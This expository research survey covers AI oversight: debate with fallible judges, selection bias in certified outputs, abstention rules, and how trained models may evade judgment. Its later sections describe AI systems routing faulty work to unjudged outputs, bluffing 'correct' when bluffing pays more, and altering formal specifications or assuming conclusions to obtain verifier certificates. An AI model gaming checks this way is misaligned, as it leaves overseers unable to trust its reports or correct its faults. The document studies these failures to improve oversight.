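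Stability can make the second debater unnecessary. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, point out that debate relies on two equally capable AI systems, one of which must be truthful, and that this may not be realistic. They study computations whose result would stay the same if a small share of the oracle's answers were wrong. If that share is 1%, an AI system would have to falsify more than 1% of the answers to change the result, and 300 random checks would find at least one false answer about 95% of the time. The difficult part is checking that the system asked the right questions, since later questions can depend on earlier answers. Chen and colleagues use cryptographic methods for this.

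### When the human judges are wrong

All these protocols assume that the human judgments they rely on are correct, or that errors are too few to matter. Chen and colleagues suggest asking several people and taking the majority answer. This helps with random mistakes, but not when most people share the same misconception, and a dishonest debater could steer the argument towards questions where they do.

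In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Irving (2025) proposes a debate protocol for human judges who are wrong on at most a small share ε of questions, when nobody knows which ones. One debater, Bob, may choose up to a share ε of all questions and replace the human answer with any other whenever the debate reaches one of them. The other debater, Alice, wins only if her argument succeeds despite these replacements.

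This restores soundness. Suppose Alice defends a false claim using questions that people get wrong. Those questions make up at most a share ε, so Bob can overrule exactly those and supply the right answers. The debate then goes as it would with judges who never err, and Alice loses. But Bob can also attack a true claim by replacing right answers with wrong ones. The protocol therefore certifies a true claim only if its argument would still hold whichever permitted set of answers Bob overruled.

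For example, suppose there are 10,000 possible questions, equally common, and ε is 0.1%, so Bob can overrule 10 of them. He can't overturn a claim that depends on the majority of 61 answers, 45 of them in favour, because he would need to reverse 15, but he can overturn one that depends on a chain of five answers by reversing a single answer.

In practice, there would be too many questions for Bob to write out a list. Irving proposes saving a copy of Bob, called Cliff, at the start of the debate. Whenever a question comes up for human judgment, the judge asks Cliff whether to overrule it. Cliff returns to the saved state after each question, so Bob cannot adjust the choice as the debate goes on. The judge also tests Cliff on a random sample of questions to make sure that Cliff does not overrule too many. Irving acknowledges the weakness that Cliff may have to work out a great deal in advance.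 The argument for soundness also assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and Irving is unsure how much of the argument would hold for realistic debaters.

### Ordinary questions and debate questions

A "share of all questions" means little without stating how often each question comes up. Irving distinguishes the questions human judges normally receive from those that trained debaters end up asking them. Judges may be wrong on only 1% of ordinary questions, but if debaters learn to ask about that 1% in 40% of cases, judges will be wrong at least 40% of the time. A low error rate on ordinary questions therefore doesn't show that judges are reliable in a debate.

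A developer could instead measure errors on the questions that come up in debates, which are easy to collect once the debaters are trained. But finding the errors requires a more reliable source of answers than the judges, and the questions may be so strange that no such source exists. The debaters may also change what they ask as training continues. In a comment on the proposal, Roger Dearnaley added that people make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed or manipulated. If so, a debater may be able to raise the error rate by how it argues, even on questions people normally answer well.

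### Wei Dai's objections

Wei Dai, a cryptographer who writes about AI safety, raised two objections in the same discussion. The first was that nobody can measure ε without correct answers to compare the human answers with. Irving replied that there are two ways to set it. In some cases, a team of experts with more time can produce better answers, and comparing these with the ordinary judgments gives some information about ε if the developer knows how common each question is. Otherwise, the developer can raise ε until the protocol starts to interfere with useful work, then lower it slightly. Irving admitted that the second option "isn't amazing".

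Expert answers could reveal errors that come from haste or lack of knowledge, but not misconceptions that the experts share. The second option gives the largest ε at which the protocol is still useful, which may be smaller than the true error rate. If people are wrong on 3% of questions and the protocol stops being useful when ε exceeds 1%, the developer would set ε slightly below 1%, and the soundness argument would no longer apply.

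Dai also objected that hardly any difficult claims might survive. Dai imagined replacing the human judge with an oracle that can tell whether any given program eventually stops. Alice and Bob debate whether one particular program stops, and Bob can overrule the oracle on a share ε of all possible programs. Only a tiny fraction of the oracle's answers bear on this program, so Bob can overrule all of them. Alice could then win only by proving the answer without the oracle, which would make the oracle useless. Dai was unsure how relevant the analogy was and asked whether Bob chooses what to overrule after seeing the question under debate. In the version with Cliff, the question comes first.

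Irving's reply did not address this analogy, and the objection seems serious. In the example with 10,000 questions, Bob could overrule only 10 answers, too few to change the majority of 61 on which the claim depended. With 10 million questions and the same ε, he could overrule 10,000, including all 61. The developer could avoid this by measuring ε separately among the questions relevant to each claim, so that Bob could overrule only a few of the 61. But the protocol would then be sound only if, for every claim, people were wrong on no more than that small share of the relevant questions, even on subjects where most people share a misconception.

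## Why results on the certified subset do not carry over to the rest

An overseer that may abstain certifies outputs because they look sound, so the certified outputs are far from a random sample. Treating results on them as results for all outputs would be selection bias. The same mistake is possible in debate, where people's error rate on ordinary questions is a poor guide to their error rate on the questions that debaters choose.

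### Three ways to misread a certified subset

The simplest mistake is to treat precision as the reliability of the whole system. The overseer in the thousand-output example has a precision of 98%. A manager who takes this for the AI system's accuracy might decide that review is no longer worthwhile, expecting users to receive 20 faulty outputs a day when they would receive 100.

A deployer can also overestimate precision by measuring it with the same verifier that issued the certificates. Suppose the 12 false certifications all involve a tax rule that changed after the verifier's training. If the verifier rechecks its 600 certified outputs, it will miss the change again, and the deployer will record a precision near 100%, because the recheck tests only whether the verifier gives the same answers as before.

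This mistake has occurred in medical research. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) studies patients in hospital after a cardiac arrest. When doctors expect no recovery, they may withdraw life support, and the patient dies. The death seems to confirm the prognosis, but nobody knows whether the patient would have recovered. Researchers have often labeled such deaths as failures to recover, and models trained on those labels largely learn to predict when doctors will stop treatment.

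Finally, a developer may train or test a later system only on certified cases. Suppose a company tests a cheaper overseer on the 600 certified outputs. An overseer that called everything sound would score 98% on this test, but it would also certify all 43 faults in the remainder. Shen and colleagues found a less extreme case among 2,497 patients, 1,429 of whom had outcomes that nobody could observe. Some models ranked the other patients about equally well but predicted substantially different chances of recovery for these 1,429. A hospital that compared how well the models ranked patients with known outcomes would have missed the difference.

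### Bail decisions and selective labels

Researchers know this problem best from bail decisions. If a judge releases a defendant before trial, the court later learns whether they came back for trial or committed another crime, but if the judge detains them, nobody learns what they would have done. In 2017, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised this as the selective labels problem, in which a past decision determines whether anyone sees the outcome.

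Suppose a developer uses court records to train a program that predicts misconduct. Let *X* be the recorded facts about a defendant, *Y* the outcome, and *D* = 1 a decision to release. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (De-Arteaga, Dubrawski and Chouldechova, 2018) explains that the program estimates P(*Y* | *X*, *D* = 1), the chance of misconduct among defendants with those facts whom a judge released. The court wants P(*Y* | *X*), the chance among all defendants with those facts.

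More records of the same kind don't help. Chen, Li and Mao (2025), in *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers*, point out that as the records grow, the measured error rate approaches the true rate for released defendants, which can differ from the rate for all defendants. Judges also act on information that the records omit. If two defendants have identical records and the judge releases only the one with a supportive family in the courtroom, that defendant's behavior is a poor guide to how the detained one would have behaved.

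The same problem affects lending, where a bank never learns whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes the core difficulty as evaluating a new system with data collected under the old one. An AI deployer who releases only certified outputs will get complaints only about those outputs. But the deployer can audit the withheld outputs and usually determine whether they are sound, whereas a court cannot find out what a detained defendant would have done.

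### Why reweighting fails

Statisticians often correct for uneven selection by giving more weight to the kinds of cases that are underrepresented. Suppose an AI system writes 800 short code changes and 200 long ones. The overseer certifies 720 of the short changes, 18 of them faulty, and 50 of the long ones, 10 of them faulty. The fault rate among certified changes is 28 in 770, or 3.6%. To estimate the rate for all changes, the deployer lets each certified short change stand for 800/720 short changes and each certified long one for four long changes. This gives an estimate of

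18 × (800/720) + 10 × 4 = 60 faults in 1,000 changes, or 6%.

The estimate is right only if the certified long changes are as likely to be faulty as the other long changes. With a competent overseer they are less likely to be faulty, because it tries to certify the sound ones. The deployer could try to fix this by comparing only outputs with the same confidence score, but reweighting also requires every kind of output to have some chance of selection, a condition called positivity or overlap. With a fixed threshold of 0.8, an output with a score of 0.6 has no chance of certification. Its weight would be 1/0, and no certified output has the same score.

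De-Arteaga and colleagues argue that positivity rarely holds when people decide which outcomes become visible. In New Hampshire, for instance, a defendant arrested for murder may be ineligible for release, so the records may contain no similar defendants who went free. A program can still extrapolate from other defendants, but no one can use the records to check whether the extrapolation is correct.

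De-Arteaga and colleagues tested whether results on selected cases carry over to the rest, using records from a child-maltreatment hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Call workers choose which reports to investigate, and only for those is it known whether the child was later placed outside the home. The researchers altered the records so that workers correctly screened out every report except those they had been almost certain to investigate. A model trained only on investigated reports then did badly on the screened-out ones, and testing it on investigated reports did not reveal the problem. In the unaltered records, the same kind of model agreed fairly well with the workers about the reports they had confidently screened out. Training only on selected cases therefore does not always make a model fail on the rest, but testing it on those selected cases cannot show whether it does.

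One proposed remedy is to assume that experts are right wherever they almost always screen a case out. This might work for outputs that several overseers consistently reject, but not for abstentions, because an overseer who abstains makes no prediction. Someone who assumed that all 350 outputs in the remainder were faulty would be wrong about 307 of them.

Another approach uses differences in leniency between judges. If a court assigns cases to judges at random, the outcomes of people whom only lenient judges release give some information about the people whom strict judges detain. A deployer could assign outputs at random to two overseers with thresholds of 0.9 and 0.7. The outputs that the lenient overseer certifies with scores between 0.7 and 0.9 would show how faulty that part of the strict overseer's remainder is, but would give no information about outputs below 0.7. Chen, Li and Mao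 show that differences between judges determine the exact error rate only under assumptions that they consider too strong, so they also derive bounds.

A more reliable fix is to add randomness. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) treats abstentions as missing answers and estimates how well a classifier would have done had it answered. The biggest obstacle is again positivity, the requirement that the decision to abstain be partly random. Randomly auditing outputs below the threshold meets this requirement.

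### Worst-case bounds

Even without an audit of the remainder, a deployer can work out the lowest and highest possible overall fault rates. In the thousand-output example, the certified outputs contain 12 faults and the rejected ones 45. The 350 outputs in the remainder could all be sound or all be faulty, so the overall fault rate is

- at least (12 + 45 + 0) / 1,000 = 5.7%
- at most (12 + 45 + 350) / 1,000 = 40.7%.

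The range is 35 percentage points wide because the remainder makes up 35% of the outputs. Checking more certified outputs would not narrow it. (The calculation already assumes that the deployer knows the 12 and the 45 exactly. If these were estimates from a sample, the range would be wider still.)

Bounds of this kind go back to the economist Charles Manski's work in 1989. In *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels*, Liu, Molinari and Velez (2026) apply them to algorithms that regulators must assess for accuracy and fairness. They warn that accuracy figures based only on observed outcomes may be too high, so documents that rely on them could mislead a regulator.

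The deployer can narrow the range with assumptions. Rambachan, Coston and Kennedy (2022), in *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding*, limit how far the unobserved cases can differ from observed ones with the same recorded features. In a simple version that ignores the features, a deployer might assume that the remainder's fault rate is between 2%, the rate for certified outputs, and 10%. The remainder would then contain 7 to 35 faults, and the overall fault rate would be 6.4% to 9.2%. The true overall rate, 10.0%, is outside this range because the remainder's true fault rate is 12.3%, higher than the deployer assumed possible.

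A safer approach is often to ask how bad the remainder would have to be to change a decision. If the deployer can accept an overall fault rate of 8%, the remainder can contain at most 80 − 57 = 23 faults, a rate of 6.6%. The deployer then has to judge whether the outputs the overseer could not assess are likely to be that good. Rambachan and colleagues use this kind of "breakdown" calculation on loan applications to an Australian bank, where a standard analysis suggested that a credit score was more accurate for applicants with higher incomes. They calculate how much rejected and accepted applicants would have to differ for this gap to disappear, so that readers can decide whether such a difference is plausible.

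### What a small random audit adds

An audit of the remainder replaces these assumptions with evidence. If the deployer audits 50 randomly chosen outputs from the remainder and finds 6 faults (12%), the exact binomial 95% confidence interval for the remainder's fault rate is 4.5% to 24.3%. The deployer then multiplies these rates by 350 and adds the 57 known faults to estimate the total.

| | Low end | Best estimate | High end |
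|---|---|---|---|
| Fault rate in the remainder | 4.5% | 12.0% | 24.3% |
| Faults among its 350 outputs | 16 | 42 | 85 |
| Faults among all 1,000 outputs | 73 | 99 | 142 |
| Overall fault rate | 7.3% | 9.9% | 14.2% |

Fifty audits have cut the range from 35 points to about 7. An audit of 200 outputs with the same share of faults would narrow it to roughly 8% to 12%. (The audit covers a sizeable part of the remainder, so the true intervals are slightly narrower.)

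The sample has to be random. If reviewers choose the 50 outputs that are quickest to check, or those that users ask for most urgently, the result has the same selection bias as the certificates. The auditor also has to reach a verdict on every sampled output. If the auditor finds 6 faults but cannot judge another 10 outputs, the fault rate in the sample could be anywhere from 12% to 32%, even before sampling error. This is a real possibility, because outputs that confuse an overseer may also confuse an auditor. The estimate also applies only to the system as it was during the audit. (Audits can also change what a system gains from producing faulty work, but that is a separate use.)

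### Abstention can widen gaps between groups

An overseer may be much less accurate on some groups of outputs than on others, and abstention can widen this gap. In *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) trained image and text classifiers on five datasets and let them abstain when their confidence was low. Average accuracy rose on all five datasets, but the gap between groups often widened.

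When the model abstained more often, the group with the lowest accuracy usually improved much less than the other groups. On MultiNLI, where the model judges whether one sentence follows from another, abstaining on half of all cases raised the worst group's accuracy from 65% to 75% and the next-worst group's from 77% to 95%, so the gap between them grew from 12 points to 20. On CelebA, where the model judges hair colour in photographs, the worst group's accuracy fell as the model abstained more. On the other three datasets, it sometimes rose slightly and sometimes fell.

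The models had learned shortcuts. One task was to detect fluid around the lung on chest X-rays. Doctors often treat this fluid with a chest tube, so a model can learn to look for the tube instead. It then does badly on patients who have fluid but no tube, including untreated patients, who most need a diagnosis. It is also confident about many of these wrong answers, so raising the confidence threshold does not remove them.

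Jones and colleagues use the margin to explain the effect. The margin equals the model's confidence when it is right and the negative of its confidence when it is wrong. With a threshold of τ, the model abstains on every case with a margin between −τ and τ. In a group where the model is usually right, most margins are well above zero and few wrong answers have a margin below −τ, so abstaining removes nearly all the errors. In a group where the model is usually wrong, abstaining removes a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones.

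The table shows three invented groups whose margins follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1.

| Average margin | Accuracy without abstention | Accuracy with τ = 1 | Share of cases decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 84.1% | 95.6% | 52.3% |
| 0.25 | 59.9% | 68.2% | 33.2% |
| −0.25 | 40.1% | 31.8% | 33.2% |

Jones and colleagues proved that for bell curves and many other symmetric distributions, abstention always raises accuracy if it starts above 50% and always lowers it if it starts below. They also compared each classifier with a hypothetical one that gave the same numbers of right and wrong answers but spread them over the groups at random. The real classifiers did substantially worse than the hypothetical ones on the worst group, so the wider gaps between groups did not come simply from having fewer answers.

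An overseer could easily have the same problem. Suppose it has learned that code with thorough comments is usually sound, and an AI system writes thorough comments on faulty code in a rare programming language. The overseer will certify much of this code with high confidence. Raising the confidence threshold will mostly remove the certificates it was less sure of, including those for sound code with few comments.

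Training can reduce the problem. When Jones and colleagues trained models to minimise error on the worst group instead of average error, abstention improved accuracy for that group on every dataset they tested. But the developer has to know the groups during training, and a deployer may not know which outputs share a hidden weakness.

### "Inconclusive" in firearms comparison

Forensic scientists have argued for years about how to count abstentions. Firearms examiners compare marks on bullets or cartridge cases to judge whether the same gun fired them. They can answer "identification" (same gun), "elimination" (different guns) or "inconclusive". US judges often consider a method's error rate when deciding whether to admit evidence, so how researchers count inconclusive answers can affect criminal trials.

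Monson, Smith and Peters (2022), in *Accuracy of comparison decisions by forensic firearms examiners*, report a study by the FBI Laboratory. The researchers asked 173 volunteer examiners to make 8,640 deliberately difficult comparisons. The table shows three ways of calculating the error rate from the study's counts.

| Comparison | Wrong | Inconclusive | Right | Error rate, inconclusives correct | Error rate, inconclusives left out | Error rate, inconclusives wrong |
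|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bullets, different guns | 20 | 1,861 | 961 | 0.7% | 2.0% | 66.2% |
| Bullets, same gun | 41 | 288 | 1,076 | 2.9% | 3.7% | 23.4% |
| Cases, different guns | 26 | 1,434 | 1,375 | 0.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% |
| Cases, same gun | 25 | 339 | 1,056 | 1.8% | 2.3% | 25.6% |

Most studies use the lowest error rates, which count an inconclusive answer as correct or at least as not wrong. According to *Shining a Light on Forensic Black-Box Studies* (Khan and Carriquiry, 2022), a major testing service counted inconclusive answers as errors until about 1998, and high error rates in ballistics seem to be part of the reason it stopped.

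In *State v. Adams* (Egan, 2025), the Oregon Court of Appeals reversed a defendant's convictions after a challenge to cartridge-matching evidence. In the FBI study of such matching, examiners who gave a firm answer were right about 97% of the time or more. Techdirt's *Oregon Appeals Court Says Bullet Cartridge Matching Is Just More Junk Science* quotes a passage about an expert who wanted the study's inconclusive answers counted as errors. By that expert's calculation, the overall error rate was 53% for bullets and 44% for cartridge cases. Comparing these rates to a coin flip is misleading, given how accurate the firm answers were.

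Dror and Scurich (2020), however, make a serious argument that an examiner who answers "inconclusive" when the evidence is good enough to decide has made an error. If such answers don't count as errors, examiners can improve their scores by avoiding difficult comparisons. There is some evidence that they do, since Undark (2026) reports that examiners who knew they were being tested gave more inconclusive answers. *Validity of forensic cartridge-case comparisons* (Guyll, Madon and colleagues, 2023), a study of 228 examiners, found that some frequently answered "inconclusive" when the cartridge cases came from different guns, while others rarely or never did.

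Arkes and Koehler argued in 2021 that a firearms examiner's inconclusive answer cannot be right or wrong because it makes no claim about the guns. A badly damaged bullet may not have enough marks for anyone to decide. *Blind testing in firearms* compares such cases to the detection limit of a toxicology test, below which the laboratory cannot measure a substance reliably. The paper also accepts that an inconclusive answer can be a sign of a mistake in the analysis. One proposal is for a panel of experts to decide which comparisons contain enough information for a firm answer. Critics object that an examiner who correctly identified a gun would then be counted as wrong whenever the panel thought the evidence too weak.

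No single error rate settles the dispute. Swofford, Lund and colleagues (2024), in *Inconclusive decisions and error rates in forensic science*, point out that a method would have an error rate of zero if it always answered "inconclusive". But if every inconclusive answer counted as an error, declining to judge an unmarked bullet would be as wrong as linking it to an innocent person's gun. Swofford and colleagues recommend that studies report how often each answer occurs for same-gun and different-gun comparisons. They also want evidence on whether the examiner in a particular case followed the method. Reporting the full counts seems right, because readers can calculate any error rate from them but cannot recover them from an error rate.

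The full counts also show that inconclusive answers are evidence about whether the guns were different. In the study by Guyll and colleagues, examiners gave inconclusive answers in 6.5% of same-gun comparisons and 35.9% of different-gun comparisons. They correctly eliminated 99.1% of different-gun pairs if these answers are excluded, but only 63.5% if they are included. An inconclusive answer multiplied the odds that the guns were different by about 5.6, so Guyll and colleagues want prosecutors to disclose such results to the defence. In the thousand-output example, the overseer abstained on 43% of faulty outputs and 34% of sound ones, so an abstention multiplies the odds of a fault by only about 1.26.

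A defendant whom an examiner has linked to a gun mainly needs to know what share of identifications are false. In the FBI study, 20 of the 1,096 bullet identifications were false. That is 1.8%, however one counts the inconclusive answers. This share depends on how often the compared bullets came from the same gun, which was about a third of the time in the study. If it had been only a tenth, and examiners had behaved in the same way, 7.6% of identifications would have been false.

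Examiners may behave differently in casework than in a test. If pressure to help an investigation turned one in fifty of the 1,861 inconclusive answers on bullets from different guns into identifications, false identifications would rise from 20 to about 57. Nobody knows whether casework has this effect, but a study in which examiners know they are being tested cannot rule it out.

The published counts also omit comparisons that examiners never completed. In data from two studies of forensic examiners, Khan and Carriquiry found evidence that examiners who made disproportionately many errors also left disproportionately many comparisons unanswered, so the reported error rates are probably too low. An AI deployer could make the same mistake by recording only verdicts, which would leave out every output on which the overseer crashed or ran out of time.

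## Whether trained systems learn to avoid being judged

In the worked examples so far, outputs ended up in the remainder because the overseer could not assess them, and the AI system had no incentive to avoid a verdict. If training rewards the system for outputs that receive no verdict, faulty work may also begin to collect in the remainder through routing, which means shifting hard or faulty work to where no overseer will judge it.

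### The argument for routing

The argument that trained systems will do this has four premises:

1. The system can influence whether the overseer judges an output.
2. An output without a verdict pays the system more than a faulty output that the overseer catches.
3. Training strengthens whatever behaviour exploits this difference.
4. Nothing later corrects the result.

If all four hold, the deployer may see nothing wrong. Suppose the overseer in the thousand-output example was rejecting 45 faulty outputs a day, and the system learns to make 30 of them too obscure to judge. Coverage stays at 60% and precision at 98%. Total rejections fall from 50 a day to 20, which looks like progress. But the remainder now has 73 faults among 380 outputs, so its fault rate has risen from 12.3% to 19.2%.

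The first premise is plausible, because an AI system often controls things that affect how often overseers abstain. The reviewer that Han and colleagues tested deferred more often when it saw many actions at once, and an agent may choose how many to submit together. Some of the verifiers that Sheshanarayana and Goli tested also abstained more often when summaries hid part of the record, and an agent may write its own summaries. In both experiments, though, the researchers set these conditions, not the agents. A deployer can also control them by fixing the number of actions per review and keeping a separate record of what the agent did.

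### A game in which abstention deters manipulation

The second premise depends on what an abstention is worth to the system. *When In Doubt, Abstain* (Alkarmi, Huang and Liu, 2025) studies a game in which an abstention is worth nothing to the agents being judged. The overseer announces its rules first, and each agent then decides whether to make its case look better than it is, as a job applicant might with a CV.

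In their main example, every case has a true quality *x*, spread evenly between −2 and 2, and is sound if *x* is above zero. A certificate gives the agent a utility of 1, while a rejection or an abstention gives it 0. The agent can present the case as having quality *z*, but this lowers its utility by an amount that grows with the square of the distance between *z* and *x*. The manipulation range *K* is the largest distance worth faking. With *K* = 1, the loss is (*z* − *x*)², so faking a distance of 1 cancels the gain from a certificate.

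An overseer that cannot abstain certifies everything that appears to be at zero or above. Every faulty case between −1 and 0 is then faked to appear at zero, and the overseer certifies it. These are a quarter of all cases, so if each error counts as a loss of 1, the overseer's average loss is 0.25.

Now suppose the overseer can abstain for a loss of 0.2, and does so on every case that appears to lie between −1 and 1. A case must then look like a 1 to be certified. A faulty case at −0.5 would have to fake a distance of 1.5 at a cost of 2.25, which is more than the certificate is worth, and no other faulty case gains by faking either. Sound cases between 0 and 1 do fake their way up to 1, and the overseer correctly certifies them, but they bear the cost of faking to get a certificate they deserve. The overseer abstains only on the faulty cases between −1 and 0, so its loss is 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05.

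Alkarmi and colleagues also prove that the best abstention rule never leaves the overseer worse off than never abstaining, but this is true almost by definition, since the overseer could always choose never to abstain. Abstention is less dependable as a deterrent. When manipulation is easy enough that *K* = 3, the best rule halves the number of faulty cases that manipulate, but those that still manipulate fake a much greater distance, so the average distance over all cases rises from 0.5 to 0.625.

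### The same game when abstentions pay

The deterrent works because the agent gains nothing from an abstention. In practice it may gain something, for example if a deployer releases some of the remainder or a developer gives partial reward for outputs the overseer could not assess. The following calculation, which is not from Alkarmi and colleagues, extends the game to this case. It keeps *K* at 1 and the abstention band between −1 and 1, but makes an abstention worth 0.25 to the agent.

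The system now has a reason to manipulate faulty cases below −1, which the overseer used to reject. Reaching the edge of the band at −1 is worth 0.25, so the system gains by faking a distance of up to 0.5, which moves all cases between −1.5 and −1 into the band. For a sound case at *x*, seeking a certificate yields 1 − (1 − *x*)² and staying put yields 0.25, so seeking one is better only if 1 − *x* is below √0.75, or about 0.87. The system therefore stops seeking certificates for sound cases between 0 and about 0.13.

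The table also shows the extreme scenario in which an abstention is worth as much as a certificate. The last column shows faulty cases that would reach users, as a share of all cases, if the deployer released the whole remainder.

| Value of an abstention to the agent | Certified | Abstained | Rejected | Overseer's loss | Faulty cases released |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 0.05 | 25.0% |
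| 0.25 | 46.7% | 40.8% | 12.5% | 0.08 | 37.5% |
| 1 | 25.0% | 75.0% | 0% | 0.15 | 50.0% |

Precision is 100% in every row, so the certificates would not reveal the change. The overseer's loss stays below the 0.25 it would have without abstention, but only because the calculation assigns a loss of 0.2 to every abstention, whatever happens next. If the deployer releases the uncertified remainder, an overseer that abstains does no better than one that cannot when abstentions earn no reward, and does worse when they earn one.

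Some cases are in the band only because Alkarmi and colleagues make it symmetric around zero. An overseer could instead reject everything that looks faulty and abstain only between 0 and 1. If abstentions earned no reward, the remainder would then be empty, because the system would fake its way to a certificate in sound cases and give up in faulty ones. If abstentions earned a reward of 0.25, faulty cases between −0.5 and 0 would move into the band, and every case in the remainder would be there because of the reward.

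Unlike the agents in this game, a language model in training neither knows the rules nor calculates perfectly, so whether it learns to behave as they do is an empirical question.

### Training on a verdict that no one checks

Few experiments test routing directly. In published work, no one seems to have trained a system against an overseer with all three verdicts and tracked where the faulty outputs went. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) comes closest.

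In one experiment, small language models judged whether a Python function was correct. A model could answer "buggy" and give an input on which the function fails, which a program can check. Or it could answer "correct", which tests cannot confirm because they cover only some inputs. The reward was *r* for a counterexample that passed the check, nothing for one that failed, and always *b* for "correct", even when the function was buggy.

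If a model's counterexamples pass the check with probability *p*, trying to find one earns an average reward of *pr*. The model therefore gets a higher average reward from trying than from bluffing when *pr* > *b*. This is Chow's rule applied to the system's choice, with bluffing as the safe option.

Bottman and Oblomkov trained the models with GRPO, a method that samples several answers to a question and strengthens those that score above the group's average. One model started with *p* = 73.5%. With *b* = 0.3 and *r* = 0.388, an attempt earned it 0.735 × 0.388 = 0.285 on average, slightly less than a bluff would have earned. It stopped reporting bugs within 20 training steps. The table shows how the same model behaved after 100 steps at different rewards, with one run per reward.

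| Reward *r* | *pr*/*b* | Buggy functions it called buggy | Correct functions it called correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 66% | 80% |
| 0.388 | 0.95 | 0% | 100% |
| 0.510 | 1.25 | 39% | 97% |
| 0.817 | 2.00 | 74% | 79% |
| 1.225 | 3.00 | 93% | 45% |

At a ratio of 1.25, the model at first almost stopped reporting bugs, and it was still recovering when training ended. This happened because training on correct functions also made the model more likely to call buggy ones correct. At a ratio of 3, the effect reversed, and the model called more than half of the correct functions buggy.

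The ratio of *pr* to *b* predicted the results fairly well. Bottman and Oblomkov tested it in seven conditions, including logic puzzles and school mathematics, and no run with a ratio above 1 ended in near-constant bluffing. Some runs slightly below 1 recovered from an early drop in honest answers. All four logic-puzzle runs at 0.95 did so, because the models' attempts improved until they earned more reward than bluffing. In four matching runs, Bottman and Oblomkov rewarded attempts at random, at the same average rate, so better attempts earned nothing extra. All four ended with almost no honest answers.

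This is good evidence that training can push a model towards claims that nobody checks, and that a small difference in reward is enough. It is weaker evidence for routing, in which a model keeps trying on easy cases and bluffs on hard ones, because these models mostly did not do that. In the runs that recovered, the success rate of attempts rose by 12 percentage points, but only about one of those points came from the model no longer attempting cases it would have failed. At the start of training, an update on one puzzle shifted the model's verdict on almost all the puzzles, so bluffing spread to easy and hard cases alike.

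A deployer would notice such a wholesale shift because the checkable answers disappear. A more capable model might separate hard cases from easy ones and bluff only on the hard ones, which would be much harder to notice. The experiments used models of at most 3.8 billion parameters, so they cannot show whether this happens.

### Ties and harmless gaps

The second premise may be stronger than it needs to be, since avoidance can also grow when it receives the same reward as failure. Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues (2026), in *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers*, trained a model to find counterexamples to false theorems and let it answer "none". When "none" and a wrong counterexample received the same reward, the model answered "none" 10% of the time, up from 0% before this training. With partial credit for near misses, it did so 2% of the time.

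The two versions found valid counterexamples at almost the same rate, about 50%, but when they failed, the one with partial credit gave more wrong answers. An honest "none" is better for a user than a confident mistake, so learning to withhold answers is not necessarily harmful. Routing is worse because the faulty output still exists and someone may use it.

Training does not teach a model to exploit every gap in oversight. *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model against several deliberately weakened verifiers and scored every output with an exact verifier for comparison. Gaps that left the ranking of outputs intact did no harm, because the model still got the most reward by doing the task properly. By the same logic, an overseer's abstentions should be dangerous mainly when an unjudged faulty output receives at least as much reward as the best honest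 output the system can produce.

### Certificates without proofs

A model can also avoid being judged by a formal verifier if it can edit the statement to be proved. The verifier certifies only what it can prove, but its proof covers only the statement it receives, so the model can remove the difficult part beforehand.

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, trained models to write programs together with proofs that a verifier could check. Their main benchmark, DafnyBench, uses Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier. Each task comes with a specification, such as "the position returned must contain the value sought". A model can obtain a certificate without the proof in two ways:

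- It can change the specification, for example by deleting this requirement or by restricting the program to inputs for which it is trivial.
- It can assume the conclusion, by adding a statement that Dafny accepts without proof.

A separate integrity check tests for both by comparing the submitted program's specification with the original, clause by clause, and searching for constructs that make the verifier accept something unproved. If the program fails either test, the model gets no bonus for the verifier's approval and is penalized. Ignoring small deductions for wasted turns, the rewards for a complete training episode are ordered as follows.

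| What the model does | Reward |
|---|---|
| Proves everything and leaves the specification intact | 2 to 3 |
| Makes an honest but incomplete attempt | 0 to 1 |
| Alters the specification | −1 to 0 |
| Never submits anything | −1.5 |
| Assumes what it should prove | −2 or lower |

Ma and colleagues say that never submitting is better than any dishonest attempt, but by their own numbers it is worse than altering the specification. This probably matters little, since an honest attempt is better than both.

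Training with this reward raised a 35-billion-parameter model's success rate on unseen DafnyBench programming tasks from 66.1% to 93.5%. Success required passing both the verifier and the integrity check. With a simpler reward of 1 for success and 0 for anything else, the rate reached only 71.0%. On a second benchmark, built from changes to real Python projects, the success rate rose from 56.3% to 100%.

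At the start of training on DafnyBench, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed the integrity check, depending on model size. For the largest model, the rate fell to almost zero. The check also catches carelessness, so the initial rate is not a measure of attempted cheating. In one episode, the model replaced one kind of loop with another, which the task did not allow. Two turns later it submitted an almost empty program, and the verifier approved it because there was nothing to prove.

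Not every alteration comes from training against a verifier. Banerjee, Bouissou and Zetzsche (2026) report in *DafnyPro* that general-purpose models sometimes changed the code they were supposed to prove correct. One model changed a variable's starting value from *a* + 1 to *a*. Banerjee and colleagues conclude that earlier benchmarks, whose checks missed some of these changes, overstated how often models succeed.

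Both rewards that Ma and colleagues compare include the integrity check, so their experiments do not show how far cheating would have spread without it. For the thesis *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), Max Tan trained a smaller model on Dafny tasks with a similar check, giving no reward for altered specifications. The average reward on unseen tasks rose from 0.02 to 0.58 out of 1, but some specifications were so weak that the model could satisfy them unaltered without solving the task. One programming puzzle asked for a particular quantity, but its formal specification required only that the answer not be negative, and the model returned zero. Tan inspected only five test problems for such shortcuts, so nobody knows how much of the improvement came from them.

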